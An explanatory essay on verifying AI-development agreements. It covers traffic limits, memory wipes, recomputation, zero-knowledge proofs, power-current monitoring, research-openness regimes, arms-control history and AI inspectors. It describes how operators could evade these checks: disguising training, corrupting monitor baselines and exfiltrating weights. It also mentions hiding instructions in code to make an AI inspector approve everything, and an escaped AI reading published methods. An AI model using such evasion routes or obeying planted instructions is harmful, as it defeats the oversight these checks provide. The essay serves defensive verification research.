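|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full update at every step | 1 TB | 28 hours | 10 seconds | about 10,000 times |
| Compressed update every 30 steps | 27 GB | 46 minutes | 5 minutes | about 10 times |

A tenfold slowdown is far short of the thousandfold target. Reaching that target against compressed updates would require a limit of about 90 kilobytes per second, well below what a rack needs to serve text. The true slowdown at 10 MB/s would probably be more than tenfold, because Covenant-72B used only 20 copies of the model, while a frontier data centre would need thousands, and averaging many copies wastes computation. Nobody has published such a run at frontier scale, so the size of the extra slowdown is uncertain.

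Limiting outgoing traffic is cheap and reveals no secrets, but it suits models that write text better than models that generate video, which have to send out far more data. Incoming traffic needs a limit as well, or a developer could train on hidden chips and quickly load the improved weights onto declared ones. That limit is harder to apply to models that operate a computer by watching its screen, because they have to take in far more data than models that only read text.

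### Wiping the memory

Traffic limits work better if the racks' memory is also erased. A verifier can ensure this by filling a rack's entire memory with random data and then requesting randomly chosen pieces of it. Random data cannot be compressed, so a rack that returns every piece correctly has no room left for anything else. The prover then reloads the approved weights and resumes work.

A developer training in secret would have to send its progress out before each wipe and load it back in afterwards. The full state of a training run for a trillion-weight model takes roughly 10 to 20 terabytes, because training stores several extra numbers for each weight. Sending it at 10 MB/s would take 12 to 23 days. With a wipe every day, the developer could save only 0.86 terabytes each time, so it would be limited to training methods that change the model very little between wipes.

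The verifier also has to make sure the rack does not fetch the random data from elsewhere. Speed can reveal this, since reading a server's own memory takes about a tenth of a microsecond and fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. According to Cankaya, nobody has yet demonstrated that a network probe can tell the memory of two servers apart this way. Disconnecting the rack during the wipe would be simpler.

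In a first test by Amodo Design, an engineering company that builds equipment for AI verification, wiping a rack took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes of storage unwiped, enough for at least five copies of the training state. Doing this weekly would take up a seventh of the rack's working time. Solid-state drives cause most of the delay, so the prover could keep them outside the racks. Cankaya expects wiping the remaining memory to take tens of minutes. At 45 minutes a day, wiping would take up about 3% of working time, which is tolerable but still above the 1% of hardware cost that Cankaya considers ideal for a whole verification system.

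### Recomputing a sample

Recomputation gives much stronger evidence than traffic limits, and random sampling reduces the computing power it needs. By the same rule as for inspecting buildings, if 3,000 randomly chosen jobs all give correct results, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of jobs were false, however many jobs there were. Suppose 1% of a data centre's computing power goes to recomputation, and repeating a job takes ten times as much computing power as running it the first time. The verifier can then check one job in a thousand, and a cheat would run about a thousand false jobs on average before the verifier checked one.

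Rerunning a declared job is a reliable check only if an honest job gives the same result twice. AI chips add up many numbers in parallel and round as they go, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, but adding the two small numbers first gives 101. Many engineers therefore treat small differences between runs as unavoidable noise. A cheat could blame this noise for a mismatch, hide messages in it, or use it to cover extra work on the same chips.

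The noise is mostly predictable. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that two widely used inference programs gave bit-for-bit identical results whenever they used the same type of chip, weights, number format, software versions, division of the model among chips, and batch size (the number of requests processed together). Only the batch size changes while the system is running, so the prover has to record just one extra whole number for each pass through the model. The prover would also have to avoid a few routines whose results can still vary, because their order of additions depends on which part of the chip finishes first.

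Cankaya also wrote software that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how four types of Nvidia chip round numbers. It predicted every bit of a full pass through Qwen 3 4B, a model with four billion weights. A verifier could therefore check work done on Nvidia chips without trusting or owning one. However, the software has not been optimised for speed, and frontier models are hundreds of times larger than Qwen 3 4B. An alternative is to force the chips to give the same result at any batch size. This reduced throughput by about 20% in one implementation, although DeepSeek reports only a small loss.

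It also matters who trusts the machine that repeats the work. If the verifier trusts it, the verifier can be sure which program ran and can insist on approved weights and inference code. The verifier then doesn't have to decide whether an unfamiliar program is disguised training, which no general method can do for every program. But the machine handles the prover's secrets and could leak them. Even a leak of one kilobit per second, too slow to endanger the weights, could release a 100-kilobyte description of a new training method in less than 15 minutes.

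If only the prover trusts the machine, the secrets are safer, but the verifier cannot see the program and can check only how much data went in, how much came out and how much computing was done. Daniel Reuter and colleagues have proposed a way to rule out training using only these measurements. To reproduce an ordinary answer, a machine needs a frozen copy of the model, a small amount of computing and the text, which is only about two megabytes for a million tokens (the word pieces that models read and write). To reproduce one step of a large training run, it needs the current training state, which is millions of times larger than that text. A tight limit on the size of each job might therefore permit inference but prevent training. It is not yet known whether a cheat could break training into small enough pieces to get around the limit.

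Cankaya's design avoids choosing between the prover's machines and the verifier's by using both in a sealed room and releasing only what they agree on. The drawback is that a computer the verifier controls handles the prover's data, so the room has to stop almost every bit of that data from leaking out.

### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the sealed room. It is a file that convinces the verifier that a certain calculation gave a certain result, while hiding whatever the prover wants to keep private. Let *C* be a published calculation (the steps of a language model), *x* the prompt, *y* the answer and *w* the secret weights. The prover shows that it knows a *w* for which

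*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*,

and the verifier learns nothing more about *w*. The prover also publishes a commitment to its weights beforehand, so that it cannot use different ones for each proof. The structure of the model usually has to be public. Checking a proof typically takes between milliseconds and seconds, and producing it accounts for most of the cost, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026).

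In November Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a particular model wrote a particular reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI as one possible use. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the GPU time at about 72 times that of ordinary inference on average and 94 times under the heaviest load. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 19 megabytes and takes about 20 seconds to check.

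An overhead of 70 to 95 times is manageable because the prover has to prove only the requests that the verifier picks. If a proof takes 94 times as much compute as the request itself, proving one request in 94,000 adds 0.1% to the total. FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second on one H100, or some 9,300 proofs of this length a day. If all of them are valid, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.03% of requests were misreported. Cankaya had made the same calculation for an older system, zkLLM, which took 803 seconds per proof on a model with 13 billion weights and needed 100 chips to reach about the same figure.

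In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers 17 billion requests a day, so even 0.03% of those requests would be about five million. If the requests are of similar size, though, only about 60 chips could handle them all, which is too few to matter in a race to improve AI.

The larger problem is that the proofs cover only part of what a model does. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that FlashProve by default checks only the most likely token to follow a context of up to 1,024 tokens. It also does not check the random choice that models normally make among likely tokens. Solberg's own system, also called Sable, covers every token of a reply and contexts of up to 16,384 tokens, but this takes 41 to 50 times as much computation as producing the reply. Its proofs are also not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a model's secret weights, so Sable is suitable only for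 models whose weights are already public.

Both systems also need a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers. The top-ranked next token in Sable's version of one model differs from the original's at 14% of positions. A developer would have to serve such a version to its customers or else prove every rounding step of the real chips, and Cankaya describes proving those steps as an open problem. The software may also contain mistakes. FlashProve's developers checked the protocol with a proof assistant but do not promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls the system "intermediate progress".

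Even a perfect proof covers only the job it is about. A developer could prove every answer the verifier asked for and still use the chips' spare capacity for training. Proofs therefore have to be combined with taps, so that the developer must explain all outgoing traffic, and ideally with some measure of what the chips are doing the rest of the time.

### Reading the power supply

One such measure is the electric current, which can help show whether a chip is training a model or running inference. In each training step, a chip runs data forward through the model, works backward to find how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory and draws less power, so the current dips briefly. Inference involves only the forward part, so it lacks this dip. Chips also report their own power use, but the operator's software reads these reports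 and could falsify them, so the verifier can instead measure the current with its own probe clamped around the supply cable.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a probe on one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of seventeen language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. They then disguised training as inference in four ways, and tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises. For the hardest, it caught 48–88%, depending on the model, and adding a rule that looks for a dip in the recording raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%. Even the largest slowdown only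 makes training take about three times as long, so preventing disguised training depends mainly on detecting it.

A classifier of this kind may fail when someone disguises prohibited work in an unexpected way. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, avoids this by training a detector only on permitted work and flagging everything that looks different. On 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training, under five kinds of evasion. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden between periods of inference, typically within three seconds.

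The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day, though one alarm is too few to estimate the rate well. Power readings are therefore more useful for choosing which jobs to recompute than for accusing anyone. The test used a tiny model, with 168 million weights, and Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who adapts the evasion to it.

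The monitor depends on a baseline, which the verifier records on the prover's own chips. Some faulty baselines are easy to notice. When Kimpson left idle time out of the baseline, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A corrupted baseline is more dangerous, because if the operator trains a model during the recording, the monitor accepts training as normal and later misses it without any sign of a fault. The verifier can test the monitor on known training, but a monitor with a slightly corrupted baseline may pass this test and still miss disguised training. So the verifier also needs independent evidence of what ran during the recording, perhaps from recomputation. It could also record the baseline on its own chips, though their current may not match that of the prover's chips exactly.

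Provers might object to the probe as well, since attackers have used similar signals to recover the structure and even the weights of models. A coarser probe might be acceptable to both sides, since Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier did almost as well with 1/256 as many measurements per second.

Other researchers are looking for ways to tell how busy a chip is without attaching anything to it. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores giving a chip prescribed tasks that take up its time and memory, so that the verifier can infer from the responses how much of the chip is in use. This might reveal spare capacity that the power readings miss.

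### When inference is not harmless

Most of these methods aim to rule out training, but an AI could still pull somewhat ahead through inference alone, because automated AI researchers are running copies of a model. A developer could stop serving customers and use all its declared chips to design algorithms and write code, and it would pass every test for secret training. It could not use those chips to turn the results into a better model, but it could save the results until the restrictions end or test them on a small number of hidden chips.

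Inference also produces training data. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and the developer trains it on the attempts that worked. Generating these attempts is inference and can take up much of the computing. Declared chips could therefore generate the attempts for a hidden cluster that does only the training. Limits on traffic would not prevent this, because text is compact. A trillion tokens take up about two terabytes, which a thousand racks at 10 MB/s each could send out in less than four minutes, far less time than they would need to generate the text.

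An approved list of weights would limit the damage, because the developer could not run the improved model on its declared chips without failing a recomputation check. It would have to run the model on hidden chips, which might support only a small workforce of AI researchers. A government with more than a million hidden chips would be less constrained.

To go further, a verifier would have to look at what the inference is for. Cankaya considers using an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect, and wants software in the sealed room to read sampled jobs and judge their purpose. Such judgments lack the clear answer that comes from comparing two outputs bit by bit. For example, writing a training program for a customer may look just like writing one for the developer's own next model. If each company disclosed how much of its compute goes to research, the verifier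 would at least have a declared purpose to check the samples against.

*Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) warns against putting most technical and political effort into proving that chips do only permitted inference. The alternative is to verify training, such as by checking that no run exceeds an agreed amount of computation. This would let some training continue, but it is probably harder because the taps would have to enclose a much larger group of chips, perhaps the whole cluster, or read the far faster connections inside the cluster. Plan A would start with inference-only verification and add verification of training later.

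### What is ready

Much of the basic technology is already on sale. The operator of the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its network, and phone and internet companies use taps for lawful interception. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found fifteen rely on commercial technology already in use. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

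| Method | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial taps for other industries | A fixed-circuit version that also removes hidden signals from the traffic |
| Traffic limits | Ordinary network equipment; backend cables that staff can unplug | Tests of how well low-communication training works across thousands of racks |
| Memory wipes | One early test | Faster wipes, and racks without storage drives |
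| Recomputation | Exact results on a small model | The sealed room, and faster software for large models |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Prototypes for open models | Longer texts, exact proofs of ordinary models, lower cost |
| Power sensing | Tests on single chips | Trials on large clusters, against operators who adapt |

Unplugging the backend network and limiting traffic could come first, though some developers would have to rewrite their inference software so that each request stays within one rack. Cankaya wants the full system to take weeks or months to install, using parts that factories already make. But nobody has built all of it or let skilled attackers test it, and Plan A allows one to two years to get its monitoring technology ready. Zero-knowledge proofs of frontier models, and checks that allow some training to continue, may well take longer.

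An agreement could start before then, but it would be more disruptive. David (in Somerville) (2026), who writes as a non-expert, expects in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification would then allow the owners to switch them back on. Because the lack of tools would mostly hurt the people and businesses that use AI, governments have a reason to fund their development before there is an agreement to enforce.

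## How much rivals would have to show each other

The checks described so far try to confirm a single fact, such as whether a chip ran only permitted inference, and keep everything else secret. They are not enough if developers keep training new models, because rivals would then want to know what each training run is for and whether a new method is about to speed up one developer's progress. They can't learn that without seeing some of the research. The more they see, the harder it is for anyone to race in secret. But a rival that sees a method can copy it, and one that knows how a data centre works can plan an attack on it.

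*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this trade-off is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Inspections must reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspected state becomes easier to defeat. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. If we ignore the delay before payoffs arrive, the first state keeps to the deal when

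[*p* + *q*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *pG* − *k*.

Here *p* is the chance that one attempt to arm succeeds, *q* is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, *S* is what the deal is worth to the first state, *G* is its gain from success and *k* is the cost of trying. Suppose an attempt costs 2 and succeeds 10% of the time, the deal is worth 20, and success is worth 100. The deal then holds if the chance of detection is at least one in three. If success is worth 200, that chance must be at least 89%. If success is worth more than 220, even certain detection would not be enough. A decisive strategic advantage might be worth that much, in which case transparency would work only together with some way of stopping a cheating state before it succeeds.

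### Four levels of openness

The AI Futures Project compares four regimes for research under Plan A. In all four, the American and Chinese governments can check how large data centres use their chips, model weights stay secure, and the public can still use finished models. The regimes differ in who sees the research.

The project prefers public research. Everyone else can see almost anything that a company's researchers can see, including code, training curves and the written reasoning of AI agents. Anyone can buy time on the research chips and run experiments on the newest models, even half-trained ones. The weights, much of the training data and a few settings stay in a database that nobody can open, including the company's staff.

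Under filtered research, researchers work inside a guarded area with auditors from both countries. The auditors see enough to verify the agreement and judge whether the work is safe, and they write reports on it. These reports leave the area once both sides have approved them and removed sensitive parts. Researchers also carry out what they remember when they go home from time to time.

Sealed research sites close that gap by keeping researchers and auditors inside and cutting off their communications. Even reports are risky, because someone could hide pieces of a model's weights in them. Outsiders would have to trust the auditors almost completely.

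The fourth regime bans large-scale research, as the MIRI draft agreement would. It is the strictest for developers but requires the least disclosure, because inspectors can enforce most of it by counting chips and visiting buildings, without reading any code.

| Regime | Code and experiments | Weights | Results | Progress leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public research | Everyone can read the code and run experiments | Nobody can view them | Everyone | About 67% |
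| Filtered research | Researchers and auditors on site | Leave only for the data centres that serve users | Outsiders get edited reports | About 47% |
| Sealed sites | Researchers and auditors who cannot leave | Leave only for the data centres that serve users | Outsiders get the finished models and little else | About 14% |
| No large-scale research | No new work to see | Existing weights stay secure | Inspectors see chips and buildings | Not applicable |

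Something like a weak form of the filtered regime already exists, and its limits are known. A METR employee writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, for the group's first report on frontier risks, every question to the companies needed an obvious link to the risk that an AI might act against its developer. METR could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. For months, only a few METR staff could discuss all the answers, because the companies had not yet decided what to remove. A friend of the employee compared the process to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" Auditors under Plan A would have far more access, but a small group that cannot consult outsiders could still miss problems it does not know to look for.

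### How much would leak

The percentages in the table estimate the share of new algorithmic progress that would reach outsiders, including hidden projects. The forecasters call them very rough and would like security experts to improve them. Even with public research, the share is below 100%, because some progress consists of huge training datasets that would stay internal.

Patel and Han's estimates of a 12-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better recipes offer a partial check on the 67% figure. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the total gain, so if all the recipes leaked and none of the data did, about a third of the gain would leak. However, the code that selects and generates the data would also be public, so a hidden project with enough chips could rebuild much of the data. The 67% figure is therefore believable but not precise.

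Suppose that the monitored companies make training ten times as efficient and that the percentages apply on a logarithmic scale. Leaks alone would then make a hidden project about 4.7 times as efficient under public research, 3 times under filtered research and 1.4 times under sealed research. Filtering helps only moderately because a researcher can memorise the main idea behind a new algorithm. The AI Futures Project accepts the extra leakage of public research because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than hidden projects, and it expects regulators to make fewer mistakes if outside experts can see the evidence.

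Some critics would keep the research from the public but let the two governments see it. In the discussion after the AI Futures Project announced Plan A, one participant suggested security clearances for researchers, criminal penalties for spreading advanced methods, and Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another pointed out that if someone discovered a very efficient way to build a superintelligence, both governments would know it, and each could use it without telling the other. This secrecy protects against small groups and other countries, but not against the two governments, which are best able to hide a large project.

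### Keeping the weights inside

Public research requires a way to release ideas without releasing model weights. The AI Futures Project proposes to limit data leaving the research data centres to about 1 MB/s. Buyers would bid for this capacity at auction, and everything that left would go into a public database.

The limit hardly slows the spread of ideas. A 100-kilobyte description of a training method would leave in a tenth of a second. Weights take longer, but not long enough for the limit to protect them by itself. If a model takes up *M* bytes, the limit is *R* bytes per second, and a thief can use a share *f* of the traffic, the theft takes

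*t* = *M* / (*fR*).

For a model of one terabyte and all the traffic, this is 10^12 / 10^6 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days.

| Size of the weights | All the traffic | A tenth | A hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years |
| 10 TB | 4 months | 3 years | 32 years |

A thief who bought the full capacity for 12 days would be conspicuous in the auction records. If inspectors also read the outgoing traffic, and could identify any buyer using more than a hundredth of it to send disguised weights, a theft would take about three years, and the model would probably be obsolete by then. Larger models would take longer to steal, although a thief could compress the weights, which would make the model somewhat worse. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of one would halve every time in the table. The limit would also have to cover all research sites together, or thieves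 could take a different part of the model from each.

Finished weights are more useful to a hidden project than code. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project explains that removing a finished model's safety training takes far less compute than training a new model from published code. This is why it wants to publish the research but not the weights.

### Why open research could prevent a runaway

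A developer can pull ahead by making discoveries that its rivals don't have. When research is public, that advantage lasts only until the rivals have read and copied each discovery. This holds even if the leader's AI does the research. If that AI found improvements ten times as fast as before, the rivals would speed up too.

Openness also weakens the motive for dangerous research. Some researchers want to build models that reason in strings of numbers rather than readable text. This might make the models more capable, but people could no longer follow their reasoning. Today a company has an incentive to try this before a competitor does. If research were public, competitors would get the result immediately, and the company could see that none of them was working on it in secret. Rival companies would also make good inspectors, because they have the expertise to recognise a violation and a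 reason to report it.

Speed matters a great deal here. While a leader is accelerating, the gap that a delay creates, measured in ordinary progress, is

gap = speed-up × delay.

If the leader moves at ten times the ordinary pace, publishing every three months would be too slow, because the gap could pass 24 months, the point at which the leader in the first section's example became unstoppable. A one-week delay would create a gap of only about ten weeks. The delay includes the time rivals need to put a discovery to use, so they would probably need capable AIs of their own to keep up.

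All of this concerns a developer that uses its AI for research. An AI acting on its own inside a company might be easier to catch, since many more people could search the agents' logs and written reasoning. But an AI that had already escaped could also read the published methods.

### What would remain unequal

In 2017, when most leading AI companies still published their main results, Bostrom examined this argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He wrote that developers who shared algorithms and code would differ mainly in compute and data. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a rival with a third of the leader's chips would need algorithms a year ahead of the leader's to keep up, which is impossible if everyone uses the same ones.

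Published methods may even widen the gap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older network design. The transformer needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance and 1/29 to reach a higher level. The extrapolated figure for large models in 2017 is 1/77. A developer with many chips therefore gains more from the same published idea. Two changes whose benefit grows with compute account for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the efficiency gains up to 2023 that the paper could reconstruct. The models in the experiments had at most 29 million weights, so the figures for large models depend on the trend continuing.

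The same effect limits what a hidden project can gain from published research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement (2026)* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only as far as the available training compute can exploit them. In that case, a project with a few thousand chips might get little from the newest methods. The secret project in Plan A's scenario, however, has 500,000 H100-equivalents. Running at half their rated speed, they could repeat GPT-4's training run in about a day, so the project could use any method that works at that scale.

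Openness might also help a small group if the world already has plenty of chips and only a final idea is missing. Bostrom argues that shared research would then give a small team nearly everything it needs. In a closed race, it would have to make all the earlier discoveries itself, and large teams would have a much greater advantage. Still, he thinks a small group is more likely to make one critical discovery in secret than to acquire most of the world's compute. On that view, openness shifts the advantage to whoever has the chips, and governments can at least count chips.

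Another objection is that companies would stop investing in research they had to give away. Séb Krier, who works at an AI company, argues that compulsory disclosure would damage the incentive to find new algorithms. The AI Futures Project agrees, and expects profits to fall too, but calls the weaker incentive "a feature, not a bug", because nobody can take back a discovery once it has spread. Bostrom lists reasons why some investment would continue: a company learns by doing research, can profit from a discovery before others copy it, and attracts good researchers by letting them publish. Slower progress in algorithms would help prevent a runaway, so a more serious problem is that companies with valuable secrets would lobby against the rule or try to evade it, for instance by reporting a discovery late. The METR employee expects that making research public would require "strong-arming the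 world's most powerful companies" and that the American government would have to give up much of its lead over China. The AI Futures Project says that Plan A could work with less openness.

Public research without a limit on the pace of development could make the race more dangerous. A leader that needs six months to make its AI safe can take that time if it is well ahead. If a dozen competitors have the same methods, at least one will probably go ahead without the safety work. Plan A addresses this by applying the same limits to everyone, so openness depends on those limits. Bostrom adds that developers who share code are more likely to build systems with the same flaws, which weakens the case for having several AIs.

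Rivals that can see a dangerous method still have to agree to ban it. In Plan A's scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning while people use them. The whole world notices, and the two presidents argue until they agree on a ban. One critic of the AI Futures Project objects that this is not a procedure, and that governments would not sign a deal that left such disputes to be settled by threats. The project replies that arguing over shared evidence is still better than the present situation.

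### What arms inspectors achieved

Arms control offers decades of experience with rivals inspecting each other. For much of the Cold War, the Soviet Union treated foreign inspectors as spies. In 1955 it rejected President Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal to let the two countries photograph each other from the air. The suspicion was reasonable, since inspectors can recruit informants and learn where to aim weapons. Coe and Vaynman found that this concern affected almost every arms negotiation between the two countries. Most of their agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor without entering the other's territory. The same was true between the world wars, when the most successful agreement limited the building of large warships, which spies could count.

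In early 1963, negotiators came close to a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so verifying the ban would require on-site inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. The two sides also had other differences, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required such inspections.

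Neither number of inspections came from a technical calculation, and neither was large enough to catch many tests by chance. Suppose there were 100 suspicious tremors in a year and five of them were tests. Three random inspections would have a 14% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 31% chance. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Even so, each government was mainly deciding how much uncertainty it could accept. Governments negotiating over AI would face the same decision about data centres, and a technically adequate number of visits might still be politically impossible.

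Later treaties went much further. The START treaty of 1991 and its successor, New START, let American and Russian inspectors visit each other's missile bases. New START allowed each side up to 18 visits a year. To check compliance, inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads, but the host could cover the warheads first to hide their design, which it most wanted to keep secret.

The visits lasted only while both governments wanted them. They stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. *CSBA's Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that the two countries extended the treaty in 2021 for five years, to February 2026. Russia left the treaty's transparency process in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

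Refusing an inspection does not prove guilt either. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive searches for banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that it feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, and that it was not hiding weapons. The inspectors could never reassure other governments, which contributed to the 2003 war. A government that keeps foreigners out of a data centre might likewise be protecting military secrets, and the other side would have to decide what to do without knowing why it refused.

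Rivals sometimes change their minds about inspection. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make an agreement possible. States that had expected to be deceived may then take a calculated risk on a deal with intensive verification. States that already had an informal understanding prefer light monitoring.

### Where software is different

An inspector can count covered warheads without learning how to build one, but an inspector who reads a training program can reuse its main ideas at home. Cryptographic proofs would be the closest equivalent to the covers, since they can confirm facts about a program without revealing the rest of it. But they can confirm only facts that the parties specified beforehand, and a dangerous new method may not fit any of them. And once thousands of people know an algorithm, nobody can get rid of it the way countries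 dismantle missiles.

Data centres, unlike missile bases, have civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that states want to limit a technology's military use without losing its civilian benefits. The same AI chips may serve hospitals, banks and an army, so an inspector who examines what the chips are running could learn about all three.

Daley sees a deeper difference between nuclear weapons and AI in what the two sides want. Some nuclear agreements rested on rough equality, since each side could destroy the other and neither expected to win. In AI, however, a small lead might become permanent. A government that is behind would welcome advance notice of its rival's training runs, but one that expects to win has little reason to give it. Daley therefore thinks mutual warning is most plausible when neither side is confident that a temporary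 lead would last.

Hardware fits the comparison with nuclear controls better. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each item on the international control list for nuclear exports, while only one to three companies carry out many steps in making AI chips. Belfield proposes to increase disclosure gradually. Companies would first announce large training runs, then give auditors anonymous reports on how busy their chips are, and later admit inspectors. Governments could test each stage before agreeing to the next.

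Disclosure that is safe at first may not stay safe. Daley warns that better AI analysis helps monitors detect cheating but also lets them infer more secrets from the same records. A log of chip use that reveals little today might let a stronger AI work out how a rival trains its models. The parties would have to keep reviewing what they share, including records they have already handed over and cannot take back.

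## Whether AI systems could inspect one another

An inspector who reads a rival's training program can bring its main ideas back to their own project, so developers have good reason to refuse the most revealing inspections. An AI might instead read the project's code and logs, answer one agreed question, and have its memory erased before anyone could ask it anything else. People would use such an inspector mainly to check on rival developers, though it might also find an AI working without permission inside a company. Separately, AIs might watch each other to protect themselves, since an AI that pulled far ahead could threaten other AIs as well as people. Such mutual monitoring would matter most once AIs act on their own.

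### An inspector that forgets what it reads

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AIs could analyse code and commands inside a rival's data centre and report only whether the rival was creating destabilising new models. It calls this idea speculative but increasingly plausible. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes how such an inspection could work. The two sides first agree on the inspecting model, the exact question, the records the model may read and the answers it may give. The question might be whether any job in last month's records trained a new model without approval, with "yes" and "no" as the only permitted answers.

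The inspected side then loads its records into an isolated machine. The model reads them, and a simple filter blocks everything except a permitted answer, which both sides receive. The model's weights stay fixed, so it cannot learn from the records, and the operators wipe the machine afterwards. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that nobody can wipe a human inspector's memory.

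Limiting the possible answers reduces how much information an inspection leaks, since a yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit. But even a few bits can be valuable, and twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one possibility from about a million. In an example from Harack and colleagues, the inspecting state tests whether a rival's AI can recognise a particular camouflage pattern, and so learns of a weakness in the rival's military. The inspected side will therefore want to read each question first and refuse the harmful ones, but the inspecting side may want to keep its questions secret, because a cheat who knew them could prepare records that pass. Harack and colleagues suggest a partial solution, in which neutral states could examine the hidden questions and refusing a plainly harmless question should arouse suspicion.

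Each side has to trust several things besides the question:

| What could go wrong | Who would lose | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The answers leak secrets | The inspected side | Fixed answers and a limit on the number of questions |
| The machine keeps a copy of the records | The inspected side | Isolation, and a wipe that both sides watch |
| The inspector secretly favours its maker | Either side | Several inspectors from different makers |
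| The records are false or incomplete | The inspecting side | Comparison with hashes from network taps |
| The records contain text that manipulates the inspector | The inspecting side | Tests in which experts try to fool it |

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a working prototype for a related task: answering one party's questions about another's confidential document. The prototype runs small language models (seven to nine billion weights) inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that the machine's owner cannot look into. The chip signs a record of which model ran, its input and its output. Duddu and He also trained the models to resist attempts to extract secrets, and added a second model that checks each answer and rewrites it if it reveals too much. Without these defences, hostile questions extracted protected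 details, at least in paraphrase, 59–100% of the time, depending on the model; with them, the rate fell to 1–3%.

Even a 1% leak rate is too high if a rival can keep asking questions. If each question has an independent 1% chance of success, a rival that asks a hundred has a 63% chance of extracting something. These models answered in free text, though, and a filter that passes only "yes" or "no" would leak far less. Hardware is a harder problem for rival states. Duddu and He assume that everyone trusts the chipmaker and that nobody reads secrets from the chip's power use or timing, while Cankaya's design for checking workloads assumes that neither state would trust a chip the other had made. An AI inspector for governments would probably have to run in the sealed room Cankaya describes, on computers from both sides.

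### Who inspects the inspector

An article on the website Lawfare argues that code makes a better inspector than a person because both sides can examine every byte of it and check that it retains and transmits nothing unnecessary. That works for a program that compares two numbers, but less well for a language model, whose judgement comes from billions of weights that nobody can check line by line. The two sides can confirm that they are running the agreed model, but they still have to find out how well it judges.

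States could test an AI inspector by planting violations in realistic records and counting how many it misses. If it finds all 300 planted violations, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of violations of that kind. They would learn little about kinds that nobody thought to plant, and a state that expects to cheat will look for those.

The inspected side also writes the records that the inspector reads. It could hide a comment in its code that instructs the AI inspector to approve everything, or describe a training run in words that the inspector tends to misread. Scher and Thiergart therefore say that AI inspectors would need to be much harder to trick. In late 2024 they rated the idea as moderately feasible and one to four years away. If both sides need to examine the inspector's weights, tricking it becomes easier, because each side can keep a copy and practise against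 it until something works.

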